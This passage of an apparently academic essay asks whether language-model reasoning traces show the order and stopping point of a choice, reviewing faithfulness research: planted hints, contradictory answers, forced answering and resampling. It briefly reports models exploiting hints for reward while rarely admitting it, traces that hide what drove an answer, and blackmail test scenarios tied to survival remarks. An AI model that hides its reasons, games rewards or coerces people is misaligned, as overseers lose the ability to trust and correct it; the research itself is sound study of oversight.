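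More direct support comes from Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. They gave twelve language models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with the question removed so that only the answer options remained. The models still beat chance, and the researchers wanted to use the traces to find out how. Before doing so, they put the traces through three checks that are standard in research on faithfulness:

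- They compared each model's answers with and without written reasoning. The models kept the same answer far more often than chance would predict.
- They gave GPT-5 the traces of three of the models and asked it to work out which option each model had picked. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time.
- They altered the options in 42 questions, for example by duplicating the correct one or replacing one with "banana". The same three models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

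The traces passed all three checks, and Balepur and colleagues treat them as "soft evidence" of how the models choose. That description is fair, but the traces are weaker evidence of search than of strategy. None of the checks tests the order in which a model considered the options or the point at which it stopped. The first check also casts doubt on the view that the search takes place in the text, because a model that picks the same option without writing anything may not have needed the written search. A trace would pass the second check even if the model had settled on an option beforehand and then argued for it, since GPT-5 only has to identify which option the argument supports. The third check is the most demanding, because a trace that hid an obvious influence would fail it, but the researchers made only 42 alterations to test this and chose conspicuous ones.

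### Turning a trace into an order and a stopping point

To use a trace as search data, a researcher needs to decide, before looking at the results, on rules for identifying the search order and stopping point from the text. The first step is to split the trace into sentences and decide whether the model is restating, evaluating or adopting each option a sentence mentions.

A sentence restates an option if it names the option or repeats what the question said about it, as in "Supplier D delivers in two days" when the question gave the delivery time. A sentence evaluates an option if it works out the option's value or compares it with a standard or another option, as in "D delivers in two days, which is faster than we need". A sentence adopts an option if it presents the option as the choice, even provisionally. Rejecting an option counts as evaluating it. Announcing a step, as in "Let me look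 at D", counts as none of the three, because the model may not take that step.

The search order is the order in which the model first evaluates the options. Restatements don't count, because models often begin by copying out the list in the order of the question, and counting those mentions would make every model appear to search from top to bottom. If a single sentence dismisses D, E and F together as over budget, the researcher should record a tie, since the text gives no order among them. Returns to an earlier option don't change the order, but they are worth marking separately, because a change of direction in the text may be a sign that the model's confidence has changed.

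The end of the search is harder to define. In a trace, it could be the last sentence in which the model evaluates a new option, the written commitment, where the text first presents the model's final answer as its choice, or the end of the text. In the experiments with people, the corresponding moments would be when a participant looked at the last new option, when she first selected her final answer, and when she pressed submit. These three points can be far apart. When Balepur and colleagues read traces for complete questions, they found that superficial remarks, such as calling an option a "textbook example", normally came after the model had solved the question. A researcher who took the end of the text as the end of the search would treat those remarks as part of how the model found its answer.

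Researchers have coded traces sentence by sentence on a large scale, though in mathematics rather than choice. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) adapts a scheme that the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld developed from hundreds of hours of video of people thinking aloud as they worked on problems. The adapted scheme gives each sentence one of eight labels: reading the problem, analysing it, planning, carrying out a step, exploring a tentative idea, verifying, monitoring (short remarks such as "Wait") and answering. The study collected responses from 15 models to 100 competition problems, about 411,000 sentences in all.

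There were too many sentences to label by hand, so Li and colleagues labelled 7,067 themselves and tested four language models against those labels. GPT-5 did best. It received a guidebook with definitions and examples, the sentences before the current batch with their labels, and the whole response being labelled, and it had to give a short reason for each label. It agreed with the human label on 86 per cent of sentences. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

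The overall figure hides differences that matter for coding choices. The label for answering is the closest to adopting an option, because it covers both provisional and final answers. By the researchers' count of hits and errors, people had given this label to 416 sentences, and GPT-5 found 405 of them. But it also gave the label to 53 sentences that people had labelled otherwise, mostly as verifying, carrying out a step or analysing. A few extra sentences would hardly affect a study of how much text goes into answering, but one false label early in a trace puts the written commitment in the wrong place.

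A coder who sees the whole response, and so knows that the model ends with C, may read a lukewarm early remark about C as a commitment. It would be safer to code choices one sentence at a time, with the rest of the trace and the final answer hidden.

The labels also suggest why the three ends need to be marked separately. Across the reasoning models, sentences that give an answer are rare until near the end of the trace, while verifying becomes steadily more common. On easy school problems, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode used 56 per cent of its tokens for verifying. If a model choosing a supplier behaved similarly, more than half of its text might be checks, many of them on an option it had already settled on.

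Li and colleagues did not record which answer each sentence was about, so a study of choice would have to add that. Wurgaft and colleagues' work on recordings of the Game of 24 shows that coders can track both content and order. The team had language models turn each transcript into a diagram of the positions the player considered and the order of the steps, then compared the diagrams with ones that two of the researchers had drawn for 50 recordings. Every model agreed with the researchers significantly less than the researchers agreed with each other, though the best came close. The researchers each took more than eight hours to code the 50 recordings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded all 4,947 usable ones in under two hours for $74. Measuring agreement between human coders on a sample is therefore feasible, and a study of choice should report it separately for the commitment and the search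 order.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has to choose among six options, A to F, worth 52, 61, 74, 58, 88 and 72. The question describes the options without giving these values, so the model has to work them out. A researcher runs the question twice, first with the options listed from A to F and then in reverse. The table shows what three kinds of chooser would do if they always started at the top of the list. The third decides in advance how many options to look at, as online book buyers seem to do.

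| Chooser | Listed A to F | Listed F to A |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer with a reservation level of 70 | Evaluates A, B and C; takes C | Evaluates F; takes F |
| Maximiser | Evaluates all six; takes E | Evaluates all six; takes E |
| Chooser who evaluates four and takes the best | Evaluates A, B, C and D; takes C | Evaluates F, E, D and C; takes E |

The researcher can tell these three apart by their final choices because the order has changed. With the first list alone, the satisficer and the chooser who always evaluates four options both take C, so the researcher would need a record of the search to tell them apart. Here is a trace that a model might write for that list, with the codes beside it.

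| | Sentence | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The options are A, B, C, D, E and F. | Restates all six |
| 2 | A comes to 52, which is too low. | Evaluates A |
| 3 | B comes to 61, still short. | Evaluates B |
| 4 | C comes to 74, and that would do. | Evaluates C |
| 5 | I should look at D as well. | Announces a step |
| 6 | D comes to only 58. | Evaluates D |
| 7 | I'll take C. | Adopts C |
| 8 | At 74, C is good enough. | Evaluates C again |

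The search order is A, B, C, D. The model evaluates its last new option in sentence 6, commits to C in sentence 7 and stops writing after sentence 8.

If the trace records the search, it contradicts the prediction that a satisficer who has not examined every option takes the last one she examined. The last new option the model examined was D, but it chose C and never evaluated E or F. No reservation level explains this choice. The model would have stopped at A if the level were 52 or lower, at B if it were above 52 but no higher than 61, and at C if it were above 61 but no higher than 74. With any level above 74, it would have continued past D to E and chosen E, the best option. The trace does not fit maximising either, since a maximiser would have evaluated E.

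Going back to C fits a chooser who looks at four options and takes the best. It also fits a satisficer whose standards fall, as Simon thought they would when good options are hard to find. She might have started out wanting 80, lowered her standard to 70 after four options fell short, and gone back to C. The sentence "At 74, C is good enough" doesn't show which kind of chooser she is, because either could have written it.

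Sentence 4 makes the verdict even less certain. "That would do" might mean that C is acceptable (an evaluation) or that the model has chosen C (an adoption). If it is an adoption, the written commitment moves from sentence 7 to sentence 4. If the researcher also treats the commitment as the end of the search, the model stopped at the first option above 70, as a satisficer would, and then checked one more option. If the researcher treats the last new option as the end, the model is still not a satisficer. The same trace can therefore support or refute satisficing, depending on how the coder reads "that would do" and how the researcher defines the end. Researchers must settle both rules in advance, and they should report the result under each definition of the end.

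Real traces contain similar returns to an earlier option. Balepur and colleagues print one in which a model sees four statements about tectonic plates without the question. It dismisses the first two as false, finds the third only partly true, dismisses the fourth, and then reconsiders the third and settles on it. The model evaluated every option, so the prediction about the last option does not apply. A maximiser would go back to the best statement, and so would a satisficer who had found nothing good enough.

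### When the trace is missing or summarised

All of this coding requires the text that the model wrote. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google introduced ways for developers to receive a summary of a model's reasoning in place of the full text. What a company shows differs between models and changes over time, so a researcher has to check it for each model and date.

A summary of the eight-sentence trace might read: "I compared the options and chose C, which scored well above A and B." It omits D, mentions C before A and B, and contains no statement of commitment that a coder could place before or after the other evaluations. A reader would conclude that the model satisficed and stopped at C. The summarizer has access to the outcome, so it may put the chosen option first simply because that makes a clearer account. Even if the original trace records the search, that does not justify inferring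 search order from a summary.

The final answer cannot replace the trace as evidence of the search. Li and colleagues coded the visible responses of three models whose reasoning they could not see (OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash). Exploring took up less than 1 per cent of the tokens, compared with 9 to 14 per cent for the open models whose full traces they had. The visible responses looked like those of models that do not reason at length before answering.

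Some answers also come without any reasoning to read. In *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 decided whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples, with a setting that let it choose how much to reason. Answers that used more than 400 reasoning tokens were worth about ten times as much, on average, as those that used none, measured against rejecting the sample. So whether the model reasons seems to vary with the case. A study that codes only the traces that exist will describe how the model chooses on questions where it writes at length, which may differ from how it chooses on the rest.

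For these reasons, researchers who want to read search order and stopping from text do better with open models such as DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, which they can run themselves to see every token. This limits what they can conclude about the most capable commercial systems, whose full reasoning may be visible only to the companies that make them.

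## The view that the trace is an account fitted to the choice

On this view, a reasoning trace is an account fitted to the model's choice, so even a complete trace may not record a search. A model that favoured supplier C from the start might discuss A and B only because a good explanation usually covers the alternatives.

Fazl Barez and colleagues estimate in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. The case against this practice starts with experiments on people.

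### How people explain their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left, but none gave position as a reason. When the experimenters asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

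Nisbett and Wilson were not sure why position had this effect. They guessed that people were following a habit of shopping around, holding off on the stockings they saw first, on the left, in favour of those they saw later. If that is right, the choice depended on the order in which shoppers looked and when they were willing to stop, and their explanations mentioned neither.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who explain a choice often do not consult any memory of how they made it. Instead, they report a reason that would plausibly lead to such a choice. Their explanations can still be correct. A shopper who says she bought a coat because it was cheap is probably right, but on this theory she is right only because the plausible reason happens to be the real one.

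They discuss an older experiment by the psychologist Maier that shows how this can go wrong. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to weight one cord and swing it like a pendulum, and people typically found it within 45 seconds of seeing the experimenter casually set a cord in motion. Under a third of them mentioned this hint, even when pressed. Some participants had also watched the experimenter twirl a weight on a cord, which Maier had shown didn't help. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

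Nisbett and Wilson chose situations for their own studies in which they expected people to be wrong, so the results don't show how often people misreport their reasons in general. They admit that their predictions about what would influence participants were no better than the participants' own reports. Their interpretation is also still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stocking study have misidentified what introspection is supposed to be about.

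The shoppers explained themselves after choosing, whereas a model writes its trace before it answers. This makes the trace look more like the running commentary that Ericsson and Simon trusted. But the order of the text is weak evidence, because reasoning can come before an answer without causing it, as Tamera Lanham and colleagues point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They call reasoning post-hoc if the model generates it after the conclusion is established. Post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. A model that had settled on C because it was the cheapest might then truthfully give price as its reason. A trace can therefore be accurate about why the model chose an option but misleading about when it chose, or the reverse.

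### Planted hints

Experimenters could show that the shoppers' explanations were incomplete because they knew something about the choice that the shoppers did not report. Researchers can create the same situation for a language model by asking it a question, then asking again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, they conclude that the hint caused the switch and check whether the model acknowledges this in its trace.

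Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They gave models worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, or told them that an authority favored a particular answer. The models' answers shifted toward the ones these cues suggested, but their reasoning did not mention the cues.

Those models had no special training in extended reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two that had such training, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used six kinds of hint and multiple-choice questions from two standard test sets, MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed the answer, Claude acknowledged it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues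 also studied models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward, and these mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Later results are more favourable. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the design with 12 open models and 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 cases where it changed the answer, with rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his scoring was more generous.

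In a simple keyword search, he also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A researcher who had only the final answers would conclude that this model never reported the hint.

The test has two practical weaknesses. First, an uncertain model may switch to the hinted option on a second run for reasons unrelated to the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and by making them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. Second, the test works only if models use the hint. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the model used planted clues much less often than earlier models, which made Anthropic's existing assessments less informative.

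### What counts as a mention

Suppose a model reads that a professor favours B. It writes, "The professor says B, but let me work this out," goes through the options and chooses B. The trace mentions the hint but presents the choice as the result of independent work. Whether this counts as acknowledging the hint depends on the scoring rule.

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways. The first used only keywords and counted 74.4 per cent as acknowledging the hint. The second also passed the traces without a keyword to a panel of three language models, which raised the figure to 82.6 per cent. The third asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and gave 69.7 per cent. The gap between the second and third methods varied greatly with the kind of hint.

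| What the hint tells the model | Keywords, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

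For the professor hint, the panel method counted 883 traces as acknowledging the hint when Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened only twice. The choice of method also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the panel method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

A mention is enough if the researcher wants to know whether a reader could have noticed the hint. To learn why the model chose B, she needs the stricter rule, because a mention followed by seemingly independent work would mislead her. But both rules apply only to the text, since Claude Sonnet 4 decides whether the written argument relies on the professor without access to what the model computed.

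### Omission and falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test on more basic grounds. A network combines many influences at once, and a short text in ordinary language has to leave most of them out, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. They offer two kinds of evidence that this is often the case.

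First, they generated 128 traces for each question and looked only at those that ended at the hinted answer. If $n$ traces did so and $c$ of them mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen traces mentions it is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

When the hint was attributed to a professor, this chance came close to 90 per cent with 16 traces for Google's small Gemma 3 model but stayed below 50 per cent for the two small Llama models. It barely rose for any of the three models when the hint was a tag in the question or a pattern of black squares marking the answers.

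The 90 per cent figure can be high even if few traces mention the hint, because the formula rises with $k$ whenever some of them do. If 10 traces in 100 mention it, the chance that at least one of 16 drawn from them does is about 84 per cent. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the rise differs by kind of hint, and take this as a sign that some hints are easier to put into words than others. That may be true, but a researcher studying one choice usually has only the trace that led to it, and in this example nine traces in ten would not mention the hint.

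Their second test asks whether the text carries the hint's influence even when it does not mention the hint. Let $x$ be the question without the hint, $c$ the trace the model wrote for it, and $c_h$ the trace it wrote when the hint was present. They give the model the question without the hint, followed by each trace in turn, and compare the probability $p$ that it assigns to the hinted answer:

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

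With the professor hint, this was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the trace helped move the model to the hinted answer. However, a trace fitted to the choice could do the same. If the hint led a model to write a one-sided case for B, reading that case would make anyone, including the model itself, more inclined to choose B. The result therefore leaves open whether the trace describes how the model came to favour B.

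Zaman and Srivastava's automatic judge was also weak. Only 36 per cent of the traces it counted as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31 per cent of all the traces that mentioned it. They repeated their comparisons with other measures of faithfulness on traces that contained no words from the hint, and report that their findings held.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, takes a similar position in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad the model uses for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as a full account of its reasoning. This is also a sensible way to read a trace for signs of search, since the text may show only part of the search.

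### Contradictory answers

The defence that a trace is merely incomplete fails if its claims change to suit the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that ask for the same comparison in opposite directions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The correct answer to one question in each pair is yes, and to the other no.

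In one pair of questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no, this time incorrectly. It answered no to the first question in 99 per cent of 200 attempts and to the second in 63 per cent.

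Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten responses to each question and counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy had to be at least 50 percentage points higher on one question than on the other. Its answers to that whole group of questions had to lean towards yes or towards no. That lean also had to favour the wrong answer on the question the model usually got wrong. By this standard, 13.49 per cent of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini and 7.42 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rates were much lower for models that reason at length, at 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget.

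These figures are low partly because the conditions are strict, and they come from models that their developers have since replaced. They also cover only questions with a correct answer. Arcuschin and colleagues note that unfaithfulness is harder to detect where several arguments are reasonable, and this is usually true of a choice between suppliers. A model that always favours the last supplier in the list could give a different reason each time without contradicting itself.

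In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed only the facts it cited, for example by giving the same film two release dates. The researchers acknowledge that the wording of the question may have led the model to recall a different date, which would make the date a cause of the answer and not a justification for it. But different recall cannot explain the median of 18 per cent of pairs in which the model cited the same facts and argued differently, as with the river. The researchers also found that the models' activations partly encoded the lean before the reasoning began.

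They found another kind of mismatch in answers to difficult mathematics problems. One problem was to find the whole numbers $n$ for which an equation has a solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried a single example for $n = 2$, found that it failed, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards. The trace contains no such examination, and the model called the step invalid when asked about it in a separate conversation. A coder should therefore count the evaluations in a trace and ignore its general statements about how thorough the search was.

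### Shopping agents

Unlike most real choices, the questions in these studies have right answers. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests a choice closer to that of a supplier. Each of 17 models acted as a shopping agent, with two product pages open in separate browser tabs, and had to put the better product in the basket. Before the agent saw the pages, the researchers added a line under one product's title on some runs, such as a claim that it was a best seller, and on others made the two products' ratings or prices identical.

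The added line raised the probability of choosing a product by 37.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 30.7 for GPT-4o, compared with 9.9 for the 30 people who made the same choices. When ratings and prices were equal, the increases for the two models were 55.9 and 62.1 points. The order in which the agents viewed the pages also affected their choices in these matched comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 47.4 points less likely to choose the product it saw first, while GPT-4.1 Nano was 92.7 points more likely to. Most models with a clear order effect favoured the second product they saw, as the stocking shoppers favoured the pairs on the right.

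The agents wrote out their thinking and kept notes before every action. Cherep and colleagues had GPT-4o read this text and record whether it mentioned the price, the rating, the added line or anything else, and which of these decided the choice. They report that the mentions "align well" with the effects they had measured by altering the pages. The agents tended to write about the things that affected their choices, which is some evidence against the view that traces are fitted to the choice.

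This is weak evidence, though, for two reasons. First, a match on average can hide many single choices in which the line changed the outcome and the agent's reasoning ignored it. Second, the instructions told agents to collect information about each product in their notes, and an agent that copies down everything will mention the line whether or not it matters. In one example, the agent's notes on a headset list the line the researchers had planted, a warning that the product could not be returned, with its price and stock number. Cherep and colleagues trust the experimental effects more than the traces.

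GPT-4o's categories also didn't include viewing order, so the study doesn't show whether any agent gave "I saw this one second" as a reason. The researchers know about the order effect because they controlled the order and compared the choices.

### Omitted reasons, omitted options, false order and false stopping points

A trace can mislead a reader about the search in at least four ways, and hint experiments measure one of them. The table applies these four ways to the trace in which the model rejects A and B, finds C good enough and never mentions D or E.

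| What a reader infers | What would make it wrong | Do hint experiments test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose C for the reasons it gives | Omitted reason: something else moved it to C | Yes |
| It considered only A, B and C | Omitted option: it also weighed D or E without writing about them | No |
| It considered A, then B, then C | False order: it weighed C first, or all of them together | No |
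| It stopped searching when it accepted C | False stopping point: it had settled on C earlier, or went on comparing afterwards | No |

Hint experiments can identify a reason behind an answer because the researcher plants the reason and sees the answer change. She then knows it mattered, even if the trace doesn't mention it. But the experiment records only the final answers from two runs, so it doesn't show, independently of the trace, which options the model weighed, in what order, or when it stopped. Studies that force early answers, steer activations, or read unwritten concepts from activations give more direct evidence on those questions.

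Suppose a remark that the purchasing manager likes C moves a model's choice from E to C, and the trace never mentions the manager. The model may have evaluated A, B and C in the order it wrote about them, and accepted C because the remark lowered the standard C had to meet. The trace would then give the correct order and stopping point but omit one reason. Or the model may have settled on C as soon as it read the remark, and written about A and B only to lead up to C, in which case the order and stopping point would also be false. A hint experiment gives both traces the same score. It would also pass a trace that cites the remark as a reason but omits a comparison with D that the model made before it began to write.

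So the rates at which traces acknowledge hints do not prove whether traces get the search order right. The rates also describe only the cases in which a hint changed the answer. In Young's experiments, this happened in 20 to 45 per cent of runs with a hint, depending on the model, and ordinary choices may contain no comparable hint.

The experiments undermine some inferences that matter for satisficing. The sentence "At 74, C is good enough" gives a reason for stopping, and these studies found stated reasons to be unreliable. The score of 74 may also be unreliable if a model that favours C rates it more generously, just as the models in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues changed release dates to suit their answers. A researcher who saw the model reject B at 61 and accept C at 74 would place its reservation level between the two, but could be wrong about both the values and the stopping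 rule.

A researcher also cannot conclude that the order of the list made no difference just because the trace never mentions it. None of the stocking shoppers mentioned position either. She could test for an effect of order without relying on the trace by reversing the list, as in the worked example.

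## The view that provisional choices should be elicited, not read

Reversing a list can show whether its order affects a model's choice, whatever the model writes about it. On a third view, researchers should study the whole search by experiment, testing what the model would choose at each point in its reasoning trace and leaving open whether the trace is a true report. Caplin and colleagues took this approach with people when they recorded provisional choices instead of asking participants to describe their search.

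A researcher who reads "C comes to 74, and that would do" does not need to decide whether the model has accepted C. She can cut the trace just before and after that sentence and see whether the model's choice changes.

### Forced answering

In forced answering, the researcher cuts a trace at some point and makes the model answer at once. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes a complete trace and a final answer, and the researcher splits the trace into sentences.
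2. She gives the model the question again, followed by only the first $i$ sentences of the trace.
3. She adds the marker that normally ends the model's reasoning, then the opening words of an answer, such as "I choose supplier".
4. The model fills in the next word, which she records as the forced answer $A_i$.
5. She repeats this for every $i$, from 0 (no reasoning at all) to $n$ (the whole trace).

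The sequence $A_0, A_1, \ldots, A_n$ is the answer trajectory. Since the network computes a probability for every possible next word, the researcher can also record the probability of each answer option, as *Reasoning Theater* (2026) does for four-option multiple-choice questions. A participant's selected sum doesn't show how strongly they favour each of the other sums.

The technique comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, where Lanham and colleagues used it to look for post-hoc reasoning. They collected 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests, cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer at each cut, and checked whether it matched the answer given after the full trace. On algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time, and the forced answers rarely matched the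 final one before the last two sentences. On three tests of school-level science, it changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time.

How much the written reasoning changed the model's answers had little to do with whether it improved them. On a test of logical reasoning, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point but changed the answers more than on any other test except algebra. This matters for choices such as which supplier to use, where there may be no correct answer and a researcher cannot use accuracy to tell whether the reasoning affected the choice.

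The traces in that study averaged four sentences, so each trajectory had only about five points. Models trained to reason at length can write more than a hundred sentences on a hard problem, which gives a much more detailed record.

### Comparison with payment at a random moment

Forced answering and random-moment payment both yield a choice for every moment of the search. Under random-moment payment, the incentive to search weakens as a round goes on. Forced answering avoids this because a language model writes its whole trace before the researcher cuts it, with no information that she will, so her later questions cannot affect the search.

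The incentive does not carry over to the model, because nobody pays it. The researcher has to assume that its training leads it, when she cuts it off, to name the option it would really choose.

A participant also selects an option before she knows that the round has ended, whereas a model may have no provisional choice until the researcher asks for one. *Reasoning Theater* notes that the network can draw on its activations from all the earlier text and has a few rounds of computation before it answers. The request may therefore cause the model to compare the options for the first time, so its answer may not reflect an earlier choice.

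The format is also a difficulty, because models seldom encounter their own reasoning broken off halfway through a comparison and followed by the start of an answer they did not write. A model may carry on reasoning instead of answering. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cuts traces of arithmetic problems and excludes the cases where this happens. The exclusion is reasonable, since the continuation is not an immediate answer, but it may remove the moments when the model was least ready to choose.

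Two recent studies suggest that how a model is asked for its answer makes some difference. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), some cut-off traces continued to an answer without the added words that force one. The answers with and without those words agreed on correctness in 85.7 per cent of cases. The study concludes that the wording matters little, but disagreement in one case in seven is enough to create false switches in a long trajectory.

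*VERS* (2026) found a larger difference. It asked the model for an answer after each paragraph of reasoning and treated the answer as settled when four in a row agreed. The settled answer was right on 39.5 per cent of questions. When the model stopped reasoning at the same point but wrote out an answer in its own way, it was right on 49.4 per cent. The reasoning was identical in both cases, so on some questions a researcher would get a different provisional choice depending on how she asked. The gain may come from further work the model does while writing out its answer.

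Forced answering has the advantage that a researcher can return to the same point as often as she likes. With an open model, she can restore the text exactly up to sentence 12, ask for an answer a hundred times, and then let the model continue from there a hundred times. Caplin and colleagues could not return a participant to the thirtieth second of a round and let her continue again.

### Resampling

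To resample a trace, the researcher cuts it at some point, has the model continue from there many times, and counts how often it ends at each answer. The continuations can differ because the random draws differ each time.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling to find which sentences in a trace matter most. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote a replacement.

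They then compared the final answers. Replacing a sentence tells the researcher little if the model writes much the same thing again, so they counted only the replacements that differed clearly in meaning. If $P$ is the distribution of final answers after these replacements and $Q$ the distribution when the original sentence stays, the importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

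$$D_{KL}[P \,\|\, Q] = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This value is zero if the sentence doesn't change how likely the model is to reach each answer. If the model is split evenly between two answers without the sentence but 90 to 10 with it, the value is about 0.51.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. At sentence 13 the model starts converting the number to decimal, which eventually leads it to the correct answer, 19. The continuations reached the correct answer less and less often from sentence 6 to sentence 12, and much more often from sentence 13. Forced answers did not show this increase, presumably because the model had only started the conversion and could not yet give its result.

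Bogdan and colleagues found the same contrast across all the traces. Sentences that carry out calculations moved the forced answers most, while sentences that make a plan or express doubt moved the resampled answers most.

Resampling takes a lot of compute. For an average trace of 144 sentences, 100 continuations from each sentence come to 14,400. If the continuations are on average half as long as the original trace, the model has to write about 30 million tokens to analyse a single trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used less compute per trace to study a general tendency. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether to interview job candidates, generated 500 traces for each version of a CV, and continued only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the probability of an interview across each group. For example,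 sentences that called the candidate overqualified tended to lower that probability. This task is closer to choosing a supplier than a mathematics problem is, since it has no single correct answer, but the model judges one candidate at a time and does not search a list.

Macar and colleagues also showed that removing a sentence once may not remove the idea. After the sentence "C would do" is removed, the model may write something equivalent two sentences later. They therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the continuation, and counted how many attempts this took. In tests where a model could resort to blackmail, remarks about its own survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and their absence hardly affected whether it did so.

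In a related experiment, researchers inserted sentences that might discourage the model from blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces had little effect on the outcome, while sentences the model had produced at that point had a much larger effect. This calls for some caution about forced answering, because the words that force the answer are also text the model would not have written there. Resampling avoids this problem because it inserts no outside text into the trace.

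### What would it choose now, and where will it end?

Forcing the model to answer after sentence $t$ estimates $p_t(x)$, the probability that it names option $x$ if it has to stop there. Resampling from the same point estimates $q_t(x)$, the probability that it finally chooses $x$ if it continues.

The two probabilities behave differently as the trace goes on. Since $q_t$ already takes account of everything the model might write next, it must equal the average of the values it could have one sentence later:

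$$q_t(x) = \sum_s P(s)\, q_{t+1}(x \mid s)$$

Here $s$ runs over the sentences the model might write next, and $P(s)$ is the probability of each. So $q$ changes only when the model writes something that it might not have written, whereas $p$ can change even when the next sentence is certain. If a model is certain to work out the value of supplier E in its next sentence, that sentence may change the forced answer from C to E, but it will not change $q$. This would explain why calculations stand out in forced answers, while plans stand out in resampling.

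Suppose a model has just written sentence 4 of the supplier trace, "C comes to 74, and that would do", and the forced answer is C. If nearly all continuations end at C, the rest of the trace is unlikely to change the choice, as we would expect of a satisficer who has just accepted C. If nearly all of them go on to E, the best of the six, the model is behaving like a maximiser who has not finished searching. The forced answer is C in both cases, so it can't show whether the search is over, although it is closer than the continuations to the provisional choice in Caplin and Dean's theory.

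If all the resampled continuations end at C, the model may have favoured C before it wrote anything, or it may have gone on to evaluate D, E and F and preferred C each time. A fixed choice therefore does not imply that the model has stopped examining options. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee would test for stopping by changing the later options, which resampling leaves unchanged.

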